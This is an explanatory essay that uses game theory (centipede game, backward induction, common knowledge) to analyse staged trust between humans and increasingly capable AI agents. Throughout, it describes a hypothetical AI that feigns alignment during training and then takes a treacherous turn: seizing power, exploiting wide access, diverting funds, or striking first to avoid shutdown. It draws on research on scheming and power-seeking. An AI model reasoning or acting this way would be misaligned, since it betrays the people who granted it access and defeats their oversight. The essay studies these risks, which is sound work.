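# Endgame Defection and Incremental Trust Between Humans and Increasingly Capable AI

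## Trust given in stages and the games that model it

People often extend trust to an AI system in stages, giving it a little access, watching what it does, and widening the access if things go well. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, contains an old argument that such arrangements fail. Suppose one side will gain by betraying the other at the last stage, when no later stage remains in which to punish it. This betrayal is called endgame defection. The other side can foresee it and has reason to quit one stage earlier, which gives the first side reason to betray before that, and so on back to the start. This backward spread is called unravelling. Economists and philosophers have disputed the argument's assumptions about what each side wants and what it knows of the other for more than four decades.

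Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, shows what the stages can look like. An agent is an AI model that can act, for example by editing files and running commands, as well as answer questions. Under manual review, the user approves each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in a mode where an automated check reviews the actions instead. On October 22, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Experienced users had already been letting the agent work for long stretches without approving each step, though they also interrupted it more often during complex tasks, according to an Anthropic study reported in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

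*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, describes the company's plan for a system "in which AI agency is incrementally expanded the more trust is established". It names two grounds for trusting anyone's judgment: direct checks on their intentions and abilities, and their track record.

The track record is the weaker ground for trust, because most of an agent's good conduct can date from a time when misconduct would have gained it little. Suppose a developer's agent begins by drafting code that a person must read and paste in. Some months later it edits a test copy of the company's software by itself, then the live version, and finally it runs the payment accounts and the logs that record its own actions. Each step makes the agent more useful but also increases what it could gain from misconduct. That gain was close to nothing when the agent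 could only draft code. Now that it runs the accounts and the logs, misconduct might gain it a great deal and go unnoticed.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each of them at each point, and a payoff to each player for every way the game can end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines an economic agent as an entity with preferences, a definition that does not require a human mind. An AI system qualifies as a player to the extent that its behaviour amounts to choosing the outcomes it ranks higher, whatever is going on inside it.

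A payoff is a number that records how much a player values an outcome, all things considered, not just in money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that players can frustrate one another in these games whether or not their goals are selfish. An AI built to cure diseases could get its highest payoff from betrayal, if it would cure more of them with nobody able to switch it off. But an AI that puts great weight on honouring trust gets a low payoff from betrayal, however much money or computing power it would gain. We call an AI faithful if it honours trust even at the last stage, and opportunistic if it honours trust only while that is to its advantage. The two can have the same abilities and face the same choices but still be playing different games, because their payoffs differ.

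In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, the economist Robert Rosenthal (1981) defines a strategy as a full plan that assigns a move to every point at which the player might have to choose. He defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise their own expected payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium is stable in that sense, but it need not be good for anyone.

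The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each player gets 3 points if both stay silent ("cooperate") and 1 if both confess ("defect"). If only one confesses, the confessor gets 5 and the other gets 0. Confessing always earns more points, 5 instead of 3 if the partner stays silent and 1 instead of 0 if the partner confesses. So both confess and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on puzzles of this kind at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the prison story.

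### Three models of staged trust

In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players face this choice a fixed number of times, and both know the number. Defecting in one round can bring defection in the next, which gives each player a reason to cooperate in every round but the last. In staged trust, too, an ongoing relationship discourages defection, and a known end weakens that restraint. The game also treats both sides alike, whereas people thinking about AI tend to forget that a developer can break its word too. In its constitution, Anthropic undertakes, among other things, to explain its reasoning to Claude, seek the model's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, and give it more autonomy as trust increases. The game differs from a developer granting permissions in that its stakes are the same in every round and its players choose at the same moment.

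In the one-shot trust game, one player decides whether to trust the other, who then decides whether to honour that trust. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a chapter of an open textbook, calls them the Investor and the Trustee. The Investor has 10 and can keep it or hand it over. If the Investor hands it over, it triples to 30, and the Trustee either returns half or keeps it all. A Trustee who cares only about money keeps the 30, and an Investor who expects this keeps the 10, so neither gets the 15 that each would have had if the Trustee had returned half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an argument from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* that has the same structure: you help build my house in return for my promise to help with yours, and once my house is standing I gain by breaking the promise. A human who grants access to an AI is in the Investor's position, exposed to what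 the other player does next. The game has no stages, because the Investor hands over everything at once or nothing at all.

Rosenthal's centipede game puts such choices in sequence and raises the stakes with each one. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) describes it using a growing pile of money. Two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger part of the pile, which ends the game and leaves the smaller part to the other. If a player passes, the pile grows and the other player gets the same choice. Of the three games, this one is closest to staged trust, because each pass is an act of trust that increases both what is available to the two sides and what the next player can take by ending the game.

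In every Nash equilibrium of Rosenthal's original version of the game, the first player ends it at once, but Rosenthal thought this a poor guide to what sensible people would do. In Rosenthal's view, players can never be quite certain of one another's moves and should assign them probabilities, as with any other risk. As an illustration, Rosenthal supposed that the chance of a player picking the better of two options starts at one half and rises with the size of the advantage. The last player, who gains 1 by taking, then takes with probability 0.9. The player before expects 7.3 from passing and gets 8 for sure from taking. Taking is still better, but by less, so its probability falls to 0.78. One move earlier, the chance of a pass is already about 36 percent, and as the calculation continues backward, passing becomes certain before the first move is reached. A small doubt about the last move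 therefore gives players a good reason to cooperate earlier in the game. Rosenthal conceded that the exact formula is hard to believe, but the compounding requires only that mistakes become rarer as the loss from them grows, and that both players know this about each other.

### The four-move example

A short centipede game is enough to illustrate most of the argument about humans and AI. The human moves first and third, and the AI moves second and fourth. The payoffs are ten times the dollar amounts that McKelvey and Palfrey offered students in their laboratory, as reported in *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering & Science, 1994).

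| Move | Who chooses | What "take" means | Human gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Withdraw trust before any access | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | AI | Exploit the first grant of access | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | Human | Withdraw trust and stop there | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | AI | Exploit the widest access | 8 | 32 |
| – | Nobody takes | Trust extended and honoured throughout | 64 | 16 |

The human passes by extending trust and granting the AI the next level of access. The human takes by withdrawing trust, which keeps the benefits so far and gives the AI nothing more to work with. The AI passes by honouring the trust it has received and takes by exploiting it. The AI also gains something from honouring trust. It may value continuing to run or making progress on whatever it was built to do, and a successful partnership serves those ends to some degree.

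One share is always four times the other, and the player whose turn it is can take the larger one. Both shares double with every pass. When the AI exploits its access, the human gets half of what stopping one move earlier would have brought (2 instead of 4, or 8 instead of 16). The AI gets 8 by exploiting its access at move 2 and 32 by doing so at move 4, where passing would give it 16. Both players would do far better if everyone passed, but standard theory predicts that the human takes the larger share at move 1. The students in the laboratory mostly did not do so.

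Payoffs can be compared only within a column, because the human's 8 and the AI's 8 have no common scale. The example also treats betrayal as mild, since a human whom the AI betrays at move 4 still gets 8, twice the payoff for never having trusted it. This fits a company whose agent steals some money after years of useful work, but not the kind of betrayal many writers on AI have in mind, from which nobody recovers.

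### The treacherous turn

Those writers usually start from the possibility that an AI is misaligned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls AI systems misaligned when they pursue goals different from what humans intended. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) ties alignment to the features of a system's motives that matter for safety. In game terms, a misaligned AI has payoffs other than the ones its makers meant to give it. That alone does not make it dangerous at move 4, since a system with an odd but modest goal might have nothing to gain from exploiting its access. The worry concerns misaligned systems that could better achieve their goals with more power, because the 32 is worth more to them than the 16.

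The best-known statement of the worry is an informal one in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a world where machines have for years become safer as they became smarter, with better driverless cars crashing less, for example. Researchers test an AI in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no harm. The AI behaves well, and better still as it grows more intelligent, so the researchers let it out. It then takes what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough to strike without warning and reshapes the world to suit its own goals. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains the timing by thresholds of capability. An AI does best by trading with others and seeming friendly until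 it passes the thresholds at which it can take what it wants by force and resist attempts to shut it down.

In one version of this, an opportunistic AI passes at move 2 in order to take at move 4, but Bostrom allows for others. An AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy might at first have no better method than doing good work and being pleasant. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Its earlier good conduct was sincere in that it was not planning a betrayal. In another of Bostrom's cases, an AI malfunctions in some reassuring way and accepts being shut down, because its engineers will then put more trust in a successor with similar goals. The game in that case continues across systems, so the last stage for one model is a middle stage of the whole game.

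Carlsmith separates these possibilities. The treacherous turn, as Bostrom defined it, covers any AI that behaves well while weak and dangerously when strong. Strategic betrayal is the variant in which the AI pretends to be aligned until it has enough power to stop pretending. Schemers are a narrower group, strategic betrayers that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. Carlsmith observes that in everyday use "treacherous turn" often means strategic betrayal alone. The difference matters for the games because only a strategic betrayer looks ahead as game theory assumes. The AI with the unhappy sponsor would pass at move 2 because it had not yet noticed that it could take. No threat of later punishment would be holding it back, and an interview about its plans would reveal no intention to take.

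### Betrayal at the peak, and trust that never starts

One question about staged trust is whether the AI will betray the humans when its access is widest and they have nothing further to offer or withhold. The answer depends on its payoffs and capabilities. In 2023, Carlsmith estimated part of the answer, giving about a 25 percent chance that a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat above human level, trained by the ordinary methods of the time, would be performing well in training in substantial part to gain power later. Carlsmith described the number as a gut estimate. Even a model with that motive might never act on it. If it is very cautious and waits for an unmistakable opportunity, its work in the meantime might improve human security so much that the opportunity never comes.

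The other question is whether foreseeing a betrayal at the peak destroys trust from the start. That depends on what each side expects of the other, and trust can survive even when the AI is certain to betray. Bostrom's researchers extend trust at every stage because they do not foresee the betrayal, and they lose everything. If trust had unravelled, they would have kept the AI in its sandbox and been safe.

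A faithful AI may also meet a human who cannot tell it from an opportunistic one. The human takes at move 1, and the two get 4 and 1 where they could have had 64 and 16. Neither has bad intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes's argument did not need any either, because the mere possibility that the other side might cheat is enough to set off the reasoning. Anthropic accepts that it may already be incurring a similar loss. If Claude's values are trustworthy, the company writes, it may be imposing controls that it would regret if it had better means of checking.

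## The argument that a capable AI will defect at the last stage

Under backward induction, the human's best choice in the four-move example is to withdraw trust at move 1, so a human who does this may be neither timid nor hostile. The method solves a game by finding the best choice at the last move, then the best choice at the move before it given that one, and so on back to the start. It works for any game with a known last move in which each player can see every earlier move.

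### Solving the example from the end

At move 4 the AI gets 32 by exploiting its access and 16 by honouring trust, so it exploits its access. At move 3 the human would therefore get 8 by continuing to trust the AI, not the 64 at the bottom of the table, and 16 by withdrawing trust, so the human withdraws. At move 2 the AI would get 4 by honouring trust, since the human would then withdraw, and 8 by exploiting its access, so it exploits its access. At move 1 the human would get 2 by granting access, since the AI would exploit it, and 4 by withdrawing trust. The human therefore withdraws at move 1 and gets 4, and the AI gets 1.

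A subgame is the part of a game from any one move to the end, so the whole game is also a subgame. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The four-move example has exactly one, in which each player takes at every move.

Subgame perfection rules out some plans that Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose the AI plans to take at move 2 but to honour trust at move 4, and the human plans to take at move 1 but to pass at move 3. Neither could gain by switching plans alone. The human would get 2 instead of 4 by passing at move 1, and the AI can't change its payoff because it never gets to move. Yet the AI's plan for move 4 would leave it 16 worse off if play reached that move. Nash equilibrium does not account for choices at moves that play never reaches, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so a player loses nothing by making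 a promise about such a move. Subgame perfection allows the promise only if the player would want to keep it when the time came.

### Five premises and two conclusions

For people and a capable AI, the full argument rests on five premises:

1. There is a last stage, and both sides know which one it is.
2. At that stage, betrayal pays the AI more than honouring trust.
3. Nothing binds the AI to honour trust there.
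4. Each player would choose rationally at every move, including moves that rational play never reaches.
5. All of this is common knowledge.

A rational player, in this sense, picks the option with the highest payoff given what the player knows.

Endgame defection requires far fewer assumptions than the full list. An AI at move 4, with wide access and nothing to bind it, will take the 32 if it knows that no later stage follows and chooses rationally at that move. This holds whatever the human believes, even if the human does not know that this is the last stage, and whether the earlier moves were wise or foolish.

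Unravelling also requires each player to anticipate the other's later choices. The human will stop at move 3 only if they expect the AI to take at move 4, and the AI will take at move 2 only if it expects the human to stop at move 3. To stop at move 1, the human must know that the AI will know at move 2 that the human will know at move 3 that the AI would take at move 4.

Common knowledge guarantees all such chains at once. A fact is common knowledge if it is true, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*). The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome, though critics dispute whether the assumption makes sense at moves that rational players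 would never reach. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, found that each player needs to know only about the rationality of those who move later, in a chain as long as the game. They also proved that no weaker condition on rationality and knowledge is enough for every game with the same order of moves. In the four-move example, the chain is the sentence about the human at move 1, which is already hard to follow, and a relationship with forty stages would need a chain ten times as long.

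For the centipede game, Aumann (1998) showed in *On the Centipede Game* that the argument doesn't need the assumption about moves that nobody reaches. It needs only common knowledge that players choose rationally at the moves they do reach. Suppose that, given this knowledge, play could reach move 3 but no further. Then the AI at move 2 would know that the human was about to take, and would do better to take first. The same reasoning rules out every stopping point except move 1.

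### Why early cooperation does not prevent a final betrayal

The two conclusions rest on different premises, so an objection can defeat one without defeating the other. Suppose the human at move 3 is unsure what the AI would do at move 4, but hopeful enough to pass. An AI that foresees this will pass at move 2, because it can expect 32 later instead of 8 now. The human at move 1, equally hopeful, also passes. Trust does not unravel, and the two cooperate for three moves. But the AI still takes at move 4, leaving the human with 8 instead of 16.

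Doubts about common knowledge work the same way. Balkenborg and Winter point out that if play departs from backward induction, then either the first player, here the human, is not rational or does not know that everyone will be rational later. So a critic who shows that sensible people would pass at move 1 may have shown something about what the human knows, but nothing about what the AI would choose at move 4. When betrayal is as mild as it is here, the human still does better than by never trusting the AI. When nobody could recover from the betrayal, the same doubt leads the human into the worst outcome in the game.

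A more fundamental objection concerns the AI's payoffs. If only one payoff changes, so that the AI gets 10 instead of 32 by exploiting the widest access, and both sides know this, the AI passes at move 4 because 16 is more than 10. The human then passes at move 3 (64 against 16), the AI passes at move 2 (16 against 8), and the human passes at move 1 (64 against 4). Both players are as rational and well informed as before, but backward induction now leads them to cooperate throughout.

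### When honouring trust pays more

Payoffs already include everything a player cares about, so an AI that cared enough about the human would not be choosing between payoffs of 32 and 16. Suppose instead that the numbers are sums of money, and that the AI values the human's money at some fraction of its own. Passing at move 4 costs the AI 16 and leaves the human 56 better off, so even an AI that is far from selfless would pass, as long as it values each dollar the human gains at more than 16/56 of a dollar of its own, or about 29 cents.

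The figure depends on how much the human stands to lose and the AI to gain, and with real systems both could be enormous. It also assumes that the AI values what the human values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two saints who care little for themselves but still face a prisoner's dilemma over an aid agency's donation, because one wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogota. Likewise, an AI that cared deeply about human health might betray people who wanted to make their own decisions about their own health.

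In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) argue that an AI that serves human goals while people ignore its own has no robust reason to go on cooperating once it is the stronger party. This is a good objection to relying on an AI's gratitude or prudence. It has less force against an AI that values the human's good for its own sake, since such an AI already has a reason to cooperate. However, their further point that nobody can currently verify that an AI has such a motive still stands.

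Even without concern for the other side, a player may have reason to cooperate at the last stage. That stage might be an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses a version in which each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator therefore loses a point, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it gained two. But cooperating alone gives the worst result, and with these payoffs cooperation is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to cooperate.

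Players in such a game can still betray each other out of fear rather than for gain. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) describes humanity and an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) as vulnerable to each other, and argues that the search for ways to control such an AI might cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. According to Mossakowski and Grass, Totschnig later modelled this as an assurance game and concluded that humanity should surrender first if the probability that the AGI has cooperative motives is above a moderate threshold. Mossakowski and Grass find this model too static because it gives each side only one turn and no options besides attack and surrender.

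Extending trust in stages adds rounds to the game, but the last round still poses a dilemma. If people keep the power to shut the AI down, they deter an opportunistic AI, which would gain by betraying them. But an AI with assurance payoffs, which prefers to cooperate as long as it expects people to do the same, has a reason to strike first if it expects them to shut it down. Giving up that power removes this reason but lets an opportunistic AI take everything. The right policy therefore depends on which payoffs the AI has.

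### Would a capable AI gain by betrayal?

The usual reason for expecting an AI to prefer the 32 is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as continuing to run and having money and computing power, help with almost any goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. Because nothing is known about the agent's goals, the model treats every ranking of the outcomes as equally likely. A goal counts as convergent if an agent with randomly chosen goals would more likely than not pursue it.

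Tarsney concludes that power meets this test to some degree, but that the result often predicts little. For example, control of a company's bank accounts and control of its laboratory are both kinds of power, and which is greater may depend on what the agent wants. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In Tarsney's model, an agent values a position by the best outcome it can reach from there, so a position from which it can reach every outcome is at least as good as any other, whatever its goals. The argument from instrumental convergence is therefore weakest in the middle stages of trust, and strongest at the last stage if that stage offers the AI near-absolute power.

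Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it. The argument from absolute power therefore has a limit, because an AI that has seized power can bring about many things, but not a world in which it never seized power. If the AI ranks that world highest, betrayal makes the outcome it most wants impossible.

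Whether an AI would care depends on its training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that without substantial effort to prevent it, AGIs could learn to act deceptively to receive higher reward, and could acquire goals that conflict with human interests. There are many small examples of training gone wrong. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

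Thorstad objects that these were very simple systems, and that none of their errors resembles a wish to disempower humanity. Language models understand instructions far better. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this is weak evidence about move 4, because an opportunistic AI with the same understanding would give the same answer. Thorstad grants that a system bent on disempowering people would gain little by announcing its plan.

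The argument also requires only a much smaller betrayal than the one Thorstad finds implausible. Someone who would never rob a bank might still pad an expense claim. Similarly, an AI could have scruples that stop it from seizing control of the world but not from diverting a company's funds in its last week of service. Thorstad's case is therefore much stronger against a final catastrophe than against endgame defection in general.

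Good conduct in training cannot show on its own that an AI won't defect at the last stage, because training comes earlier and an AI heading for a treacherous turn would behave well in it too. *Giving AIs safe motivations* sets out a possible way round this. If developers can get an AI to follow instructions where mistakes are safe, and can stop it from faking good behaviour, they still have to ensure that it follows instructions where mistakes are dangerous. But they could then study that as a scientific problem, without the AI manipulating the results.

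### What greater capability changes

A more capable AI could gain more by betraying humans. *Lessons from the Cold War* observes that if humanity vanished today, the AI systems that run on its data centres and power grids would eventually stop too. That dependence could end once AI controls critical infrastructure or manages autonomous robots. An AI that no longer needed people would lose less by turning on them. A more capable AI may also get around controls that would have held a weaker system, although it might be able to make promises that people can check.

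Thorstad expects AI systems' goals to go astray less as the systems become more capable and train in a wider range of settings. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence has no intrinsic connection to any particular final goal. Tarsney lists this thesis among the premises of the wider argument for catastrophic risk, but does not defend that argument as a whole. The two views are partly compatible. A more capable AI will usually understand better what people meant, which prevents betrayals that come from misunderstanding but not betrayals by an AI that understands and wants something else.

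The clearest evidence on rational choice comes from *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight language models. They played a game in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to give another player a larger benefit, and no pair meets twice. When everyone knows the number of rounds, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is never to give. In that version, models built for step-by-step reasoning mostly gave nothing, even when players could comment publicly on one another's conduct, while some chat models gave often. In a version with no fixed end, where public comments could build a reputation, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave every time. Better reasoning seems to have made the models more responsive to incentives, not simply less generous. The prompts told the models to pursue their own interest, so the experiment tests how well they pursue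 a selfish goal, not whether they have one.

Common knowledge is the premise that greater capability is least likely to make true. A more capable AI may predict people better while people find it harder to predict the AI. It could then know exactly how far the human's trust will go, while the human has only a rough idea of what the AI will do at the end. Some people would respond by refusing to trust the AI, but others would be reassured by years of good work and continue to the last stage, as an opportunistic AI would want.

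### Finding the last stage

Unlike the four-move example, AI development has no rules that fix its last stage. In this argument, the last stage is the point after which nothing people do can change the AI's payoff. People can create one by retiring a model on a date it knows, though a model with a week left may have little to gain from betrayal unless it cares about what happens after it is gone. The AI can also create one by becoming too powerful for people to stop. That point has no scheduled date, since it depends on the defences people have built as well as on the AI.

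Some writers on AI expect a single "first critical try", at which failure would be final. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* replies that people can learn from failures that are not final, such as catching an AI attempting to take over. It adds that people sometimes get complex things right on the first try, as with the moon landing, because they have practised in similar but less dangerous conditions. The disagreement is mostly about whether such conditions exist for AI. Unlike a rocket, an opportunistic AI has a reason to try to pass its tests, and the low stakes that make a test safe can also be why it behaves well.

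A gradual handover makes the last stage harder to pinpoint but doesn't remove it. Mossakowski and Grass propose something like parenting, in which people begin with strong guidance, transfer decisions to the AI in limited domains first, and increasingly negotiate with it instead of controlling it. They accept that once an AGI surpasses human abilities, people will no longer be able to enforce the arrangement. People might lose that ability at different times in different domains. For example, they could be unable to correct an AI in a computer network that only it understands, while it still depends on them for electricity.

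This vagueness hinders unravelling more than it prevents endgame defection. Unravelling requires both sides to foresee the last stage from the beginning, and they can't reason backward from an end they haven't agreed on. To defect at the last stage, the AI only has to recognise that stage when it arrives. It could misjudge the moment and defect too early. If the attempt failed, people would learn what the AI's payoffs were while they could still act on that knowledge.

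## Whether common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction

Under backward induction, the human in the four-move example takes at move 1 because they predict that the AI would take at move 2, expecting the human to take at move 3. But the AI can reach move 2 only if the human passes, and a human who reasoned backward would not pass. The prediction therefore assumes that the AI would still expect the human to play rationally after the human had done something irrational by the theory's own standard, a problem known as the backward-induction paradox.

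### What a surprising pass could mean

At move 2, the AI gets 8 by exploiting its access. If it honours trust, it gets 4 if the human takes at move 3, or 32 if the human passes and the AI takes at move 4. The two choices have equal expected payoffs when the chance of a pass at move 3 is 1 in 7 (6/7 × 4 + 1/7 × 32 = 8), and above that the AI does better to honour trust. Its best choice therefore depends on how it explains the human's pass at move 1.

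| The AI's explanation of the pass | What it expects at move 3 | Its best choice at move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The human slipped and will reason correctly from now on | The human takes | Take |
| The human hoped the AI would pass and plans to take next | The human takes | Take |
| The human is not looking ahead to the end | The human may pass again | Pass, if the chance is above 1 in 7 |

The human might also hope that the AI is faithful, but that is doubt about motives, not about rationality.

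Suppose the AI initially believes that 2 percent of humans pass at every turn without looking ahead, while the rest reason backward. If the rest all take at move 1, the AI can infer from a pass that this human belongs to the 2 percent, and it should pass too. But then a human who reasons backward should also pass at move 1, because the AI will pass in turn and the human can take 16 at move 3 instead of 4 at move 1. If everyone passes at move 1, though, the AI learns nothing from a pass, so its estimate stays at 2 percent and it should take.

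In *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022) describe the first half of this loop in general terms. A player who sees one departure from backward induction may expect another, which can make it worthwhile to depart as well. That response can in turn make the first departure worthwhile. In the example, equilibrium lies between the two extremes. Humans who reason backward pass at move 1 about 12 percent of the time, so a human who has passed has exactly a 1 in 7 chance of being short-sighted. The AI honours trust one time in seven, which makes passing and taking equally good for the humans who reason backward.

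Asheim and Brunnschweiler add that this argument against backward induction does not apply in a game where each player moves only once. If one person decided at move 1 and a stranger decided at move 3, the AI could infer little about the stranger from the first person's pass. A developer that replaces its model between stages is closer to this case, although two models with similar training may be alike enough that the conduct of one is evidence about the other.

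### Aumann's theorem

Aumann responded to the paradox by defining the terms exactly and proving that the conclusion follows. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) restates his model. A state is a complete way things could be, including every player's strategy. Players know their own strategies but may not know which state is the true one. A player knows a fact if it holds in every state they cannot rule out. A player is rational at a move unless they know of another strategy that would give them a higher payoff from that move on.

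This is a low standard. A human who passes at move 1 with only a faint hope that the AI will pass in turn counts as rational, because the human doesn't know that taking would bring more. The theorem relies on two further requirements. Players must be rational at all of their own moves, including moves that play never reaches, which Aumann calls substantive rationality, and this must be common knowledge when the game starts. *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* proves that the backward-induction outcome then follows. The result covers games in which players see all earlier moves and no player gets the same payoff from two different endings, including the four-move example.

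In this example, the proof works backward from the last move to the first, as the earlier solution did, but each step now depends on what one player knows about the other's strategy. The human knows that the AI would take at move 4, the AI knows that the human would therefore take at move 3, and the human knows that the AI would therefore take at move 2.

The players have all of this knowledge before the game starts, and the AI never reconsiders it after seeing the human pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that players in Aumann's model consider what they would do "if" play reached a certain move, even though it remains common knowledge that play will not reach it.

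### Why a surprise might end the belief in rationality

The economist Ken Binmore had questioned backward induction in 1987 and was not persuaded by the theorem. Binmore (1997), in *Rationality and backward induction*, used the centipede game to criticise formal arguments on both sides. In Binmore's view, a rational player stays on the expected path because of what the player estimates would happen off it. If the human passed at move 1, the AI would have evidence that the human was irrational and would be foolish to ignore it. A useful model of a player must therefore allow for irrational as well as rational behaviour.

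Aumann insisted that the theorem has no implications for what players would do if play left the predicted path. Binmore replied that, in that case, it also has no implications for whether staying on the path is rational, because judging a choice requires considering what would have happened after the alternatives.

Binmore offers a rival solution for a centipede game with three moves. In this Nash equilibrium, the first player is certain to take, but the second player would pass with probability 1/3 if given the chance, which makes passing as good as taking for the first player. The four-move example has a similar equilibrium, in which the human takes at move 1 but the AI would pass at move 2 with probability 1/7. A human who passed at move 1 and planned to take at move 3 would get 2 with probability 6/7 and 16 with probability 1/7, an average of 4, which is the same as the payoff for taking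 at move 1.

The case with short-sighted humans approaches the same equilibrium as their share shrinks from 2 percent towards zero. Humans who reason backward pass less and less often, but the AI still honours trust one time in seven when someone does pass. This supports Binmore's claim that theorists need not expect an abrupt change between perfect common knowledge of rationality and slight doubt about it. The human takes at move 1 in both Binmore's solution and Aumann's, but the two solutions differ in how the AI would treat a human who passed anyway.

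Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny made a more radical objection, that common knowledge of rationality cannot survive an unexpected move. The Stanford Encyclopedia works through their argument for a three-move game, and it also applies to the four-move example. To take at move 1, the human needs to know only that the AI is rational, that it knows the human is rational, and that it knows the human expects it to take at move 4. If the AI also knows that the human knows all this, it can work out that the human will take at move 1 and that its own turn will never come. If its turn comes anyway, something it thought it knew must be false. The AI's additional knowledge therefore undermines the prediction that the more limited knowledge supported. Reny later argued that common knowledge of rationality is consistent only in trivial games, where play by backward induction reaches every move.

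This shows that the AI must give up some belief, but not which one. If the human passed carelessly, the AI can't count on the human to take at move 3. But the human may have reasoned well and underrated the AI, expecting it to overlook what would happen at move 3. In that case the human will take at move 3, so the AI should take at move 2. So a surprising pass rules out common knowledge of rationality, but the human may still be rational.

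Rabinowicz (1998), in *Grappling With the Centipede*, reduces the objection to a doubt about two expectations, and cites Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden's 1989 article among its sources. Players must expect one another to act rationally at every move that play could in principle reach. They must also expect this confidence to last even at moves that only irrational play could reach. But a long stretch of irrational play might weaken a player's disposition to act rationally and, more importantly, the other players' confidence in it.

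The objection also applies to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, a player who cooperates in the first round while the partner defects gets 0 instead of 1. If the surprise leads to mutual cooperation in even one later round, the player gets 3 there instead of 1 and gains overall. Cooperating in the last round can't lead to a later gain.

### Two meanings of "if play reached this move"

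Aumann proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved that it does not. *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, presents a model in which both theorems are true. Aumann and Stalnaker differ in how they interpret the statement that a player would be rational at a move if play reached it.

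Aumann judges the AI's plan for move 2 by what the AI knows before play starts, when it is certain that the human will take, whereas Stalnaker judges it by what the AI would believe after seeing the human pass. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, holds that the rationality of a choice depends on both the player's beliefs and the player's policy for revising them after a surprise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, Aumann requires every planned choice to be rational in a single state of knowledge, while Stalnaker requires only that each be rational in some state of knowledge, which may differ from move to move.

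Halpern represents the revision policy with a function that picks, for any state and any move, the state that would hold if play reached that move. The function has to meet three conditions. First, play reaches the move in the new state. Second, if play already reaches the move in the original state, the new state is the same as the original. Third, the players' plans from that move on are the same in both states, although their beliefs about one another's plans may differ.

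To get Aumann's result, Halpern adds a fourth condition, that a surprised player must still rule out any later play they had ruled out before. An AI that began the game certain that the human would take at move 3 must remain certain after the human inexplicably passes at move 1. That is reasonable if the AI has good independent grounds, such as having watched the same person stop at that point many times. But if the AI was certain only because of a general belief in human rationality, the pass has weakened its reason for being certain.

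Belief revision can also destroy trust that backward induction would support. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents Halpern's example of a three-move game in which backward induction leads both players to continue to the end, where each gets 3. Under Stalnaker's definition, the first player can still quit at once even when rationality is common knowledge.

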